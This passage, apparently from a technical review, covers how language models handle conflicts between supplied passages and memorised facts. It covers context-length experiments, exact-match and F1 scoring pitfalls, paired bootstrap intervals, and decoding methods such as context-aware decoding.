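CAD, which amplifies the passage's influence on every token, scored below regular decoding in both rows. With the top search result, a likely reason is that CAD also amplifies unhelpful passages, but that doesn't explain the loss with the oracle reranker. The gaps are only 0.57 and 0.82 points, and Yuan and colleagues give no margin of error, though they describe CAD's results as considerably lower. Still, there is no sign here of the 2.08-point gain CAD made on conflicting Natural Questions items when LLaMA2-13B received the annotators' passages. COIECD's lead of 0.04 points with the top search result is negligible.

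### An early test with up to 100 passages

Longpre and colleagues gave their model a single edited passage. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with up to 100 passages per question, replacing the answer in all of them. Their main model was Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5 trained to answer from search results. They measured the memorisation ratio, the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers.

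| Passages per question in training | Passages per question in the test | Original answer (%) | Substitute answer (%) | Memorisation ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.1 | 50.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 1.5 |

Models repeated memorised answers less often when they worked with several passages, and more often when retrieval was worse. A single search result contained the answer to 48.5% of the questions, while 100 results contained it for 88.7%. On TriviaQA, the memorisation ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100.

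Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between these results and Longpre and colleagues' to the volume of evidence. The last row of the table counts against that, because a model trained on 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% when it read a single passage in the test. Chen and colleagues' own explanation, that a model learns to rely on passages when it usually finds the answer in them during training, fits better. Today's general-purpose models mostly haven't had this training, so the result may not apply to them.

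The memorisation ratio also excludes failures where the answer matches neither the original nor the substitute. With 50 passages, the ratio was only 2.1%, but almost half the answers were failures of this kind.

Chen and colleagues also edited only some of the passages, so that the input contained both the original and the edited answer. The model then tended to give the answer that matched its memory. An edit that misses a few mentions of the original answer could therefore increase how often the model answers from memory.

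### Length without a conflict with memory

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, added irrelevant text to unedited passages to see how much accuracy a model loses just from failing to find the answer. They kept a segment of up to 256 tokens containing the answer and put text from other questions in front of it, leaving out any of that text that also contained the answer. The table shows exact match in percent on 200 questions per dataset.

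| Model | Dataset | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SQuAD | 63.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | SQuAD | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA | 57.5 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | HotpotQA | 50.5 | 26.0 |

The losses on HotpotQA are large enough to hide most effects of a knowledge conflict. Some of the errors may instead occur because a 256-token segment can leave out one of the two paragraphs a question needs. The SQuAD losses are small for a sample of 200.

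The kind of added text matters more than the amount, at least for simple lookups. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid facts such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts. The facts were invented, so no model could answer from memory. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

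Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% without such a statement and 25% to 52% with at least one. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern. Up to 100 distractors about, for example, a "backup code" did not lower accuracy, but sentences identical to the target except for the number brought it close to zero.

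But a person couldn't tell which of two contradictory codes was intended either, so these results are weak evidence that models read badly. They are better evidence that an item stops having a clear answer once the input contains a rival answer. A missed mention of "Germany" causes the same problem in the Taiwan passage.

Blank padding isn't a safe substitute for neutral text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no padding. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with blank space.

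### The same conflict at different lengths

Few experiments vary the length of the context while keeping its conflict with the model's memory fixed. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text between their false statements about capitals and the questions. With 128 tokens about plant cells in between, Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital 93% of the time, compared with 29% with nothing in between.

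This didn't generalise. The same text raised the rate by 22.8 points for one Ministral-3 model and lowered it by 38.8 points for another. True statements about other countries' capitals lowered the rate for almost every size of Pythia. But when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false statement with a passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the claim, the rate rose for all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. A longer input can raise or lower context-faithfulness, depending on whether the extra text supports the passage answer. The inserted text also moved the statement further from the question, so the effects of length and distance are hard to separate.

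In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled comparison. For each of two models, they chose 300 questions that the model always answered the same way without a passage. They paired each question with one passage that agreed with that answer and one that contradicted it, then surrounded the passages with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The models gave the passage's answer more often when it agreed with their memory. As the text got longer, this gap grew, reaching 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and the models more often gave their remembered answer when the passage contradicted it.

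Fu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as the context grows. This may be right, but the models could also have overlooked more of the passages. A model that overlooks a passage and answers from memory is right if the passage agrees with its memory and wrong if it doesn't, so more oversights alone would widen the gap between the two cases. They also counted only answers that matched one of the two sources, which excludes other kinds of failure. Their two passages weren't versions of the same text, so one may have been harder to read.

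### Order and distractors

The order of the evidence can matter as much as its length. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models correct and false evidence together, one as text and the other as short database facts. Their benchmark, ConflictQA, is different from the one of the same name that Zeng and colleagues used. Reversing the order changed GPT-4o's exact-match score by 10.5 points when the database facts were false. It changed Llama-3.1-8B's score by 9.5 points in the opposite direction when the text was false. The score of o3-mini, a reasoning model, changed by less than one point in both cases.

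Li and colleagues measured the effect of distractors on a different kind of conflict. A model first reasoned about one version of a passage. The researchers then gave it that reasoning along with a second version that supported a different answer. On MuSiQue, adding distractors reduced how often gpt-oss-20b followed the second version from 62.1% to 41.3%. On HotpotQA, its rate fell only from 78.0% to 71.0%, and Gemma4-E4B's barely changed (74.2% to 73.9%). The competing answer was in the prompt, so these figures don't directly measure the influence of parametric knowledge.

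### A length-controlled design

A better test would put the same edited passage at several positions in inputs of several lengths, then repeat this with the unedited version. Since the unedited version contains no conflict, its score helps show how often the model fails to find the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) uses a related approach, generating factual and fictitious documents from the same templates so that their structure and questions match.

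The twin has a weakness, however, because a model that overlooks "Germany" in the original passage may still answer "Germany" from memory. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels, but facts that no model has learned can't conflict with memory. Testing a third version of the passage, with the answer removed, can show how often the model answers from memory.

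The procedure would be:

1. Choose questions on which the model has a correct memory answer, and edited passages that people can answer from. Prepare the edited, original and answerless versions of each passage.
2. Place each version at the start, middle and end of the same surrounding text, at lengths such as 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. Also test each version alone.
3. Use ordinary prose on unrelated subjects, and search it for both answers and their other names. Check that the whole input fits the model's limit.
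4. Keep the question at the end. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that unrelated chat history did the most harm when it came after the question.
5. Count passage answers, memory answers and all other replies separately. Then repeat the test with distractors on the same subject.

The table gives invented results for 500 questions, in percent.

| Input | Original passage: correct answer | Edited passage: passage answer | Difference | Answerless passage: memory answer |
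|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 98 | 76 | 22 | 60 |
| 8,000 tokens, passage in the middle | 88 | 56 | 32 | 60 |
| 8,000 tokens, passage at the start | 96 | 54 | 42 | 60 |

Scores fall by 20 points on the edited passages when the passage is placed in the middle of a long input instead of being given alone. They fall by 10 points on the original passages. The 10-point difference seems to come from the model favoring its memory over the passage more often, but the model may have overlooked more passages and answered from memory.

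Let *f* be the share of items on which the model finds the answer, and *m* the share on which it gives the memory answer when the passage has none. If it always answers correctly after finding the true answer, its score on the original passages is

*U* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*m*

which gives

*f* = (*U* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

For the passage in the middle, *f* = (0.88 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.70. The model gave the edited passage's answer on 56% of items, so it followed the passage in 0.56/0.70 = 80% of the cases where it found the answer. For the passage alone, *f* is 0.95 and the rate is also 80%, so the entire loss came from failing to find the answer.

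With the passage at the start, *f* is 0.90, but the model followed the passage in only 60% of the cases where it found the answer. The two long inputs have almost the same raw score, 56% and 54%, for different reasons. Running the same test with CAD would show whether CAD helps a model find the answer or accept it.

The calculation assumes that the edited answer is as easy to find as the original, and that a model falls back on memory equally often whether it overlooks an answer or the passage has none. *m* must be measured at every length, because Fu and colleagues found that models given only irrelevant text answered from memory more often as the text grew. The estimates are also less precise than the raw scores. With 500 questions, the 70% estimate has a margin of error of roughly eight points, which grows quickly as *m* approaches 1. Unknown items provide a check because the model can't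 answer them from memory, so its score on the original passages estimates *f* directly.

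## Scoring answers with exact match and F1

Software scores a model's output by comparing it with a reference answer. For an edited passage, the reference is usually the answer given in the passage, such as "Taiwan". Most studies report exact match (EM), which is 1 if the two texts are the same and 0 otherwise, and token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Both measures compare words rather than meanings, so a correct sentence can score lower than a wrong name.

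### Normalisation

Before comparing two answers, the software removes differences that shouldn't matter. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts the official SQuAD 1.1 scoring script, which does this in four steps:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Remove the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce any run of spaces to a single space.

"Taiwan." and "taiwan" then match, as do "U.S." and "the US".

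These rules also cause scoring errors. One Natural Questions answer, the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair, is "jet-black". Removing the hyphen turns this into "jetblack", so the reply "jet black" gets zero on both measures. Deleting the decimal point turns "3.2 million" into "32 million", so the reply "32 million" counts as an exact match even though it is ten times too large. The script counts "three" and "3" as different, and does the same with "Beyoncé" and "Beyonce".

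Other teams use slightly different rules. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) check whether an answer occurs in the passage after replacing punctuation with spaces. This makes "jet-black" match "jet black", but "U.S." becomes "u s" and no longer matches "US". Such choices can cause small differences between papers' scores, so it helps if researchers publish their scoring code.

### Exact match and token F1

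After normalisation, let *a* be the number of words in the model's answer, *r* the number in the reference answer and *s* the number they share. A repeated word counts as shared only as often as it occurs in both. Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer:

precision = *s*/*a*

recall = *s*/*r*

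F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*s*/(*a* + *r*)

If the predicted and reference answers share no words, F1 is 0. If the dataset lists several reference answers, the script keeps the highest score for each measure. It then averages these scores over all questions and multiplies by 100, counting a question with no output as 0.

Suppose the reference is "Taiwan" and the model answers "The United States fought Taiwan". Normalisation removes "The" and leaves four words, one of which is in the reference. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. EM is 0, although the model followed the passage.

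The table scores this and other replies against both the passage answer and the memory answer.

| Reply | EM against "Taiwan" | F1 against "Taiwan" | F1 against "Germany" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The United States fought Taiwan | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Taiwan, according to the text | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The Taiwanese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The United States fought Germany, not Taiwan | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
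| Germany | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fifth reply rejects the passage but still gets partial credit for mentioning Taiwan.

F1 causes a worse problem when the original and replacement names share a word. Suppose an edit replaces the Houston Astros with the Houston Rockets, and the model answers "Houston Astros" from memory. One of its two words matches "Houston Rockets", so F1 is 2/4 = 0.5. This is higher than the score for "The United States fought Taiwan", even though that answer follows its passage.

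When Lee and colleagues count how many answers each decoding method repairs or breaks, they use the same F1 cut-off of 0.5 as in their closed-book probe. At that cut-off, "Houston Astros" would count as right and the sentence about Taiwan as wrong.

Whether a method appears to help can also depend on whether answers are scored with EM or F1. On the Natural Questions items that Yuan and colleagues class as conflicting, CAD lowered FLAN-T5-11B's EM from 42.35 to 41.71 but raised its F1 from 62.69 to 63.61. Fewer of its answers matched the reference exactly, but its answers overlapped more with the reference on average.

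The gap between the two measures also depends on the dataset. With regular decoding, LLaMA2-13B had an EM of 46.48 and an F1 of 61.51 on Natural Questions, but 61.67 and 62.63 on Counterfacts. The model therefore does about equally well on both datasets by F1, but 15 points better on the false passages in Counterfacts by EM. A likely reason is that every Counterfacts answer is a name, date or number with clear boundaries, whereas many ordinary answers are phrases that a model can reasonably make shorter or longer.

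### Scoring against both answers

An exact match (EM) score of 60 means that 40% of the replies didn't match the passage answer. Neither EM nor F1 shows whether the model gave the answer it had memorized in those cases or misread the passage. To tell which happened, a researcher has to compare each reply with both the passage answer and the memorized one.

Longpre and colleagues do this with EM. They sort the replies to edited passages into original answers, substitute answers and everything else. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of original answers and *p*<sub>s</sub> the share of substitutes, the memorisation ratio is

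*M*<sub>R</sub> = *p*<sub>o</sub>/(*p*<sub>o</sub> + *p*<sub>s</sub>)

The ratio leaves out all other replies, so it can hide large differences. The table shows invented results for four models on 100 questions each.

| Model | Substitute (EM) | Original | Other | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 15 | 25 | 20% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 75 | 20% |
| C | 60 | 35 | 5 | 37% |
| D | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0% |

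Describing a model properly requires all three counts. Models A and B have the same ratio, but A gives the passage answer three times as often. Models A, C and D have the same exact-match score, but C often answers from memory and D never does.

Longpre and colleagues tested a model close to model D, a version of RoBERTa that answers by copying a span from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero, as expected, because the edit had removed the original answer. Yet at least 15% of its replies matched neither the original answer nor its replacement, and the figure was 27% on questions about news articles. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit.

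The ratio is also calculated from fewer replies than there are questions. For model B, only 25 of 100 replies count, and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 9% to 39%. For model A, it runs from about 13% to 30%.

Another limitation is that the original answer isn't always the one the model would give from memory. If a model believes that the United States fought Japan, the reply "Japan" comes from memory, but Longpre and colleagues' method would count it as "other". Comparing replies with the model's answers from the closed-book probe avoids this error.

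### What counts as "other"

Some replies count as "other" only because exact match is strict. When the original answer was "the Houston Astros", the reply "the astros" counted as "other", although its F1 against the original is 0.67.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 such replies for each of four tests. Three tests used T5, one each with same-type, alias and wrong-type swaps, and the fourth used RoBERTa with same-type swaps. The table gives the results in percent.

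| Reply | T5, same type | T5, alias | T5, wrong type | RoBERTa, same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer in other words | 7.5 | 40 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Substitute in other words | 12.5 | – | 7.5 | 25 |
| Another correct answer | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Stray piece of the passage | 17.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 65 |
| Invented answer | 47.5 | 15 | 65 | – |
| Unclassified | 2.5 | 15 | 0 | – |

For T5 with same-type swaps, a fifth of the "other" replies were really one of the two expected answers. This estimate comes from only 40 replies, so the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. If 100 replies included 50 substitutes, 10 originals and 40 others, correcting these errors would raise the substitutes to 55, the originals to 13 and the memorisation ratio from 17% to 19%. These changes are modest, but many differences between decoding methods are no larger.

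In the RoBERTa column, four of the 40 replies gave the original answer in other words. This model can only copy from the passage, so those words must still have been in the edited version, which suggests that the editing software missed some mentions of the answer.

Models invented answers most often when the original answer was swapped for one of the wrong type. Longpre and colleagues conclude that an implausible substitute makes a model more likely to invent an answer or pick a stray phrase.

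A looser rule than EM would match some of these replies to an answer, but F1 alone isn't reliable enough. The reply "georgia state university" to the question about Abby's education scores 0 against the substitute answer, "Canberra", and 0.4 against the original, "Louisiana State", because both contain "state". A rule that assigned each reply to the answer with the higher F1 would wrongly count this one as memory.

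A containment test can help by checking whether a reply contains all the words of an answer, together and in order. It correctly sorts "The United States fought Taiwan", which contains only the passage answer, and "Houston Astros", which contains only the memory answer. It finds both answers in "Germany, not Taiwan", so a person should read that reply. It would miss "the astros", so a person should also read a sample of the remaining replies.

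### Short answers score higher

If a reply contains the whole reference answer, every extra word lowers its F1. A ten-word reply that contains a two-word reference answer scores 4/12 = 0.33, while a seven-word reply containing the same answer scores 4/9 = 0.44. A method that shortens a model's replies can therefore raise its F1 without changing the answers they contain.

Lee and colleagues found such an effect in one of their six models, Mistral-7B. With no correction to its probabilities, it used 10.4 tokens per answer on ordinary passages, compared with an average of 4.8 for the other five models. It often wrote a full sentence, although the prompt asked for a few words at most. All five decoding methods in the main comparison shortened its answers and raised its F1.

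| Method | Mistral-7B: tokens per answer | Mistral-7B: average F1 | Other five models: tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 10.4 | 63.7 | 4.8 |
| CAD | 9.9 | 64.2 | 5.2 |
| AdaCAD | 9.6 | 65.5 | 4.8 |
| Random-passage contrast | 8.4 | 69.4 | 5.1 |
| Instructive Decoding | 7.2 | 69.8 | 4.5 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 7.5 | 70.7 | 4.7 |

The scores rise at almost the same rate as the answers get shorter. Some of Mistral's answers may also have become more accurate, but the averages don't show how much of the rise comes from each change.

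Lee and colleagues report, as one of their main results, that their factorized contrastive decoding method raised F1 on ordinary passages by an average of 0.8 points over the six models. Mistral-7B gained 7.0 points. Four of the other five models scored lower, and those five lost an average of 0.4 points. The average gain therefore comes entirely from Mistral-7B, whose answers became much shorter.

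The ranking of the methods is more robust. Without Mistral-7B, factorized contrastive decoding still had the highest average over counterfactual and ordinary passages, by at least 0.5 points in F1 and 0.4 in exact match.

EM also depends on answer length, because the bare answer scores 1 and a full sentence containing it scores 0. But EM gives no partial credit, so comparing it with F1 shows whether a conclusion depends on partial credit. On the same average, Instructive Decoding, which amplifies the effect of the instruction to use the passage, led CAD by 0.1 points in F1 and 1.3 points in EM.

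Reporting the average answer length next to the scores makes the effect visible. A containment test also helps, since extra words don't lower its score. But it can score long replies too highly, because they have more chances to mention the right name, so it works best alongside EM and F1.

### Multiple-choice answers

On multiple-choice questions, such as those in the counterfactual part of FaithEval, researchers report accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. This avoids most problems with wording and length, but the software still has to find the chosen letter in the reply. Lee and colleagues take the first option letter that stands alone and count a reply without one as wrong. The reply "A mineral, so C" could therefore count as option A. Their prompt asks for only the letter, which makes such replies less likely.

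The SQuAD script is unsuitable for scoring option letters. It treats "A" as an article and deletes it, so a correct "A" gets an EM of 1 and an F1 of 0.

Like EM, multiple-choice accuracy on edited or invented passages doesn't show whether a wrong answer was the memory answer or a third option, so researchers should record which option the model picked. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, while a random name would score close to 0 on NQ-Swap.

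Averaging F1 with accuracy can hide which method does better on each. Lee and colleagues average F1 on NQ-Swap with accuracy on FaithEval. CAD gained 5.5 points on NQ-Swap and 10.1 on FaithEval, while factorized contrastive decoding gained 8.0 and 6.4. CAD has the higher average gain, 7.8 points against 7.2, only because of its lead on FaithEval's multiple-choice questions.

### Alias lists

Listing other names for an answer lets "USA" match "United States". For an edited passage, both the answer in the passage and the answer from the model's memory need a list. If only one has a list, the scoring will favour that answer.

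The two lists must not overlap. People call both the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo "Congo", so if an edit replaced one country with the other, the reply "Congo" would match both lists. When Lee and colleagues used ConFiQA, they removed items whose original and changed answers shared an alias.

This filter doesn't prevent partial credit. The full names of the two countries share three words after normalisation, so either name gets an F1 of 6/7 = 0.86 against the other. The script keeps the best score over all the listed names, so a longer list also creates more chances for accidental overlap. Alias lists are safer with EM than with F1.

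### Language models as judges

A language model can grade answers by meaning. It can accept "the Taiwanese" as a correct answer, and it can reject "Houston Astros" when the reference is "Houston Rockets". But conclusions about the same method can differ depending on which model grades the answers.

In *Accept or Repair*, Lee and colleagues scored free-form answers with F1 and also had one Qwen model and one Gemma model grade them. The table shows each method's gain over plain sampling, in points, with NQ-Swap and the ordinary passages weighted equally. Accept-or-Repair, the paper's own method, keeps an answer that occurs in the passage and tries to replace one that doesn't.

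| Method | F1 | Qwen judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | +1.7 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| COIECD | +1.7 | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| Instructive Decoding | +3.7 | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| Accept-or-Repair | +5.3 | +2.1 | +3.4 |

CAD raises scores under F1 and the Gemma judge but lowers them under the Qwen judge. A study with only one judge could have reported either result.

Each of the nine methods in the paper showed a smaller gain when scored by either judge than when scored by F1. Part of each F1 gain may therefore have come from the form of the answers, such as their length, though the judges may also have been too lenient towards plain sampling. Both judges still ranked Accept-or-Repair first, so its top rank doesn't depend on counting shared words.

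A judge may also rely on its own knowledge and mark a reply wrong for giving the passage's false answer, as GPT-4o did with the toothache advice. To limit this, researchers can give the judge both the passage answer and the memory answer and ask which one the reply matches, if either, so that the judge doesn't have to decide what is true. The judge shouldn't see which method produced the reply, and people should grade a sample of the same replies to measure how often the judge errs.

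### Checking a table of scores

Simple arithmetic can reveal errors in published scores, even without the models' outputs.

**Average F1 can't be lower than average EM on the same items.** An answer that matches the reference exactly shares all its words, so its F1 is also 1. Any other answer has an EM of 0 and an F1 of at least 0. However, the July 2024 version of Yuan and colleagues' paper gives COIECD an EM of 71.57 and an F1 of 68.86 for LLaMA2-7B on Counterfacts.

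The only exception to the rule is an answer that normalisation deletes completely, such as "A". At least 160 of the roughly 6,000 Counterfacts items would need such answers to explain the gap of 2.71 points. That is implausible when the answers are names, dates and numbers, so one of the two scores is almost certainly wrong.

The error affects the conclusion because COIECD gained 3.71 points in EM over regular decoding but only 0.09 in F1. Both gains match the printed scores, so they don't show which score is wrong. Before citing the result, readers may want to check it against the August 2024 proceedings version or rerun the test with the code that Yuan and colleagues released.

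Yuan and colleagues' tables have columns for EM and F1, but for StrategyQA both columns contain the same accuracy figures, because accuracy is the measure they chose for its yes/no questions. An improvement that appears in both StrategyQA columns is therefore a single result.

**Totals should match their parts.** With regular decoding, LLaMA2-13B's scores on the conflicting and non-conflicting StrategyQA items, weighted by the size of each group, give

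0.3943 × 57.36 + 0.6057 × 96.54 = 81.09

This matches the total in the table. The same calculation gives 84.59 for CAD and 86.66 for COIECD, but the table lists 85.50 and 85.76. COIECD leads CAD by 0.26 points using the table's totals and by 2.07 points using the calculated ones.

**Percentages should correspond to whole numbers of answers.** OPT-6.7B's 40.87% on its 115 non-conflicting StrategyQA questions corresponds to 47 correct answers. On Natural Questions, the non-conflicting group has only about 26 questions, so each answer changes the EM score by almost four points. Yet the table lists an EM of 12.40 for regular decoding and 12.51 for another method. A difference of 0.11 points would require at least 800 questions. Either the scores come from a different set of questions or at least one is wrong.

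**Reported differences should match the scores they compare.** Longpre and colleagues report that training on swapped passages lowered a model's EM on its original training questions from 70.9 to 64.9, but they print the difference as −5.0 instead of −6.0. Their introduction also says F1 rose by 4% to 7% on unfamiliar questions, while their table lists gains of 4.4 and 7.1 points under EM. A printed difference that is off by 0.1 points is usually harmless, because many researchers subtract before rounding.

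Because of these errors, a single number in a table isn't enough to support a conclusion, but none of the errors proves that a method doesn't work.

### Confidence intervals from a paired bootstrap

Even correctly computed scores vary with the choice of questions. An EM of 50 on 4,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. But when two methods answer the same questions, much of this variation cancels out in the difference between their scores, because a hard question is usually hard for both.

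A paired bootstrap takes advantage of this:

1. Record both methods' scores on every question.
2. Draw questions at random until the sample is as large as the original set. The same question can come up more than once.
3. Calculate the difference between the two methods' averages on this sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

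Suppose a method raises EM from 60 to 63 on 800 questions by correcting 40 wrong answers and getting 16 wrong that were previously right. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval from about −1.8 to 7.8 points for the gain, so it could be due to chance. Pairing the scores by question gives about 1.2 to 4.8, which excludes zero. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two averages, which is a good reason to publish the score for every question.

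Questions that share a passage aren't independent, since a confusing passage can lead to wrong answers on all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore drew SQuAD questions about the same passage together. They also drew the same questions for NQ-Swap and for its original passages, and used 10,000 samples in all. Because their models pick tokens at random, they ran each test three times and gave every method the same random numbers, so two methods choose different tokens only where they score the tokens differently.

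Lee and colleagues estimated a confidence interval for the average gain from factorized contrastive decoding on ordinary passages by resampling the questions and keeping the six models fixed. The interval runs from 0.4 to 1.2 points, although scores fell for four of the six models. The average gain for these models would therefore probably stay positive with other questions of the same kind, but the interval doesn't show that a seventh model would gain, because it doesn't account for variation between models.

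## How the methods under test work

To try to make a model follow its passage more often, researchers can reword the prompt, retrain the model, alter its internal workings or adjust its token probabilities before each word is chosen. Most of the methods compared on SQuAD, StrategyQA and the swapped datasets adjust the probabilities.

### Rewording the prompt

The plain prompt used by Zhou and colleagues gives the passage, then the question. Their opinion-based prompt turns the passage into a quotation that begins "Bob said" and adds "in Bob's opinion" to the question. For example, Bob says that the United States fought Taiwan, and the model has to state whom the United States fought in Bob's opinion. The idea comes from how people read, since someone can answer a factual question from memory but needs the passage to know what Bob thinks. A better score shows that the wording works, but not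 that the model treats the question as a person would.

They also tried adding "based on the given text" to the question and putting an instruction before the passage. A language model wrote several candidate instructions from a few examples, and they kept the one that did best on a development set. The instruction can be combined with the opinion wording. Other studies use a stricter prompt that tells the model to use only the passage, even if it contradicts what the model learned in training.

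Counterfactual demonstrations are worked examples placed before the test question. Each has an edited passage, a question and the answer that the edited passage supports. For example, a passage might say that Napoleon lost at Waterloo to Portugal, and the answer given would be "Portugal". For each test question, software picks the stored examples most similar to it in meaning, up to 16 or as many as fit in the prompt.

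Ordinary demonstrations don't have the same effect, because a demonstration whose passage agrees with the model's memory doesn't show which of the two to use. Under the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 even gave the memory answer more often with ordinary demonstrations than with none. Its exact-match score still rose, presumably because the demonstrations also showed how short an answer should be. This may also explain some of the exact-match gain from counterfactual demonstrations.

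Those demonstrations also come from the same dataset and swapping procedure as the test items, so they might help less with a real document whose conflict looks different.

### Training on conflicts

Longpre and colleagues add edited passages to the training data and label each with its substitute answer. The model then sees the question about America's enemy with one passage that supports "Germany" and another that supports "Taiwan". If it answers from the question alone, it gets at least one of them wrong, so training favours using the passage.

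Context-DPO, from the team that built ConFiQA, also trains the model on what not to answer. Each training example has a faithful response, which follows the counterfactual passage, and a stubborn one, which follows the real facts. The method uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(*f*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*f*)) − ln(π(*s*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*s*))])

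Here *f* is the faithful response and *s* the stubborn one. π is the probability the model being trained assigns to a response, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model can move from the copy.

The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69, because the two models are identical at first. It falls when the faithful response becomes more likely relative to the stubborn one. This can happen just by making the stubborn response less likely, so the training can suppress answers from memory without making answers from the passage much more likely. Because the training pairs come from ConFiQA, a gain on other datasets is better evidence of a general change than a gain on ConFiQA.

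### Muting part of the network

*ParamMute* (2025) intervenes inside the model. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Several earlier studies, including Meng and colleagues' work on editing facts, linked feed-forward networks to factual recall.

ParamMute found that some of these networks, in the middle and later layers, were unusually active when a model contradicted its passage. The method weakens the activity of those networks and also trains the model to rely more on the supplied text, so a comparison with the unmodified model measures the combined effect of both changes. The muted networks may also have other functions, so it makes sense to test the modified model on ordinary passages and unrelated tasks too.

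### Context-aware decoding

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which corrects the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token, without changing the prompt or the model itself. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

At each step, CAD runs the model twice, with and without the passage. Both runs include the answer written so far. It then picks the next token *y* from

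softmax[(1 + *a*) logit(*y* with passage) − *a* logit(*y* without passage)]

The constant *a* sets the strength of the correction, and *a* = 0 gives regular decoding. Shi and colleagues used 1 for datasets of conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is a token's probability with the passage and *p*<sub>0</sub> its probability without, the new probability is proportional to

*p*<sub>c</sub> × (*p*<sub>c</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*a*</sup>

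So CAD multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on how much the passage raised or lowered it.

Suppose that a model has only two candidates for the next token. Given the edited passage about the First World War, "Taiwan" has a probability of 0.4 and "Germany" 0.6. Without the passage, they have 0.01 and 0.99. With *a* = 1, the scores are

- Taiwan: 0.4²/0.01 = 16
- Germany: 0.6²/0.99 = 0.36

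Dividing by the total gives "Taiwan" about 98%. Regular greedy decoding would have picked "Germany".

The same arithmetic can ruin a correct answer. Take an ordinary passage which says that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, but which also discusses Debrecen, the capital for a few months in 1849. Given the passage, "Budapest" has a probability of 0.6 and "Debrecen" 0.4. Without it, the model is surer of the right answer, at 0.95 against 0.05. The scores are now

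- Budapest: 0.6²/0.95 = 0.38
- Debrecen: 0.4²/0.05 = 3.2

CAD gives "Debrecen" a probability of about 89%, although the passage and the model's memory both support "Budapest". The passage made the model less certain of the right answer, and CAD amplified that change because it cannot distinguish a correction from a distraction.

Lowering the strength doesn't easily solve this. With *a* = 0.5, "Taiwan" is still the most likely answer to its question, at 84%, but "Debrecen" is also still the most likely answer to its own, at 70%. Both answers would be right only with a strength between about 0.10 and 0.16, and other pairs of probabilities would need different strengths.

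In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee and colleagues give a real example of this error. The question was who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and the passage listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama-3.1-8B answered "Rashida Jones" with regular sampling and "Zooey Rice" with CAD. They explain that CAD rewards tokens that would be unlikely without the passage, so it doesn't reward an answer the model already knows.

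Yuan and colleagues also tested a cruder related method, which they called contrastive decoding. It discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, then ranks the rest only by *p*<sub>c</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>. In the Budapest example, "Debrecen" would rank first by an even larger margin, with a ratio of 8 compared with 0.63 for "Budapest".

### COIECD

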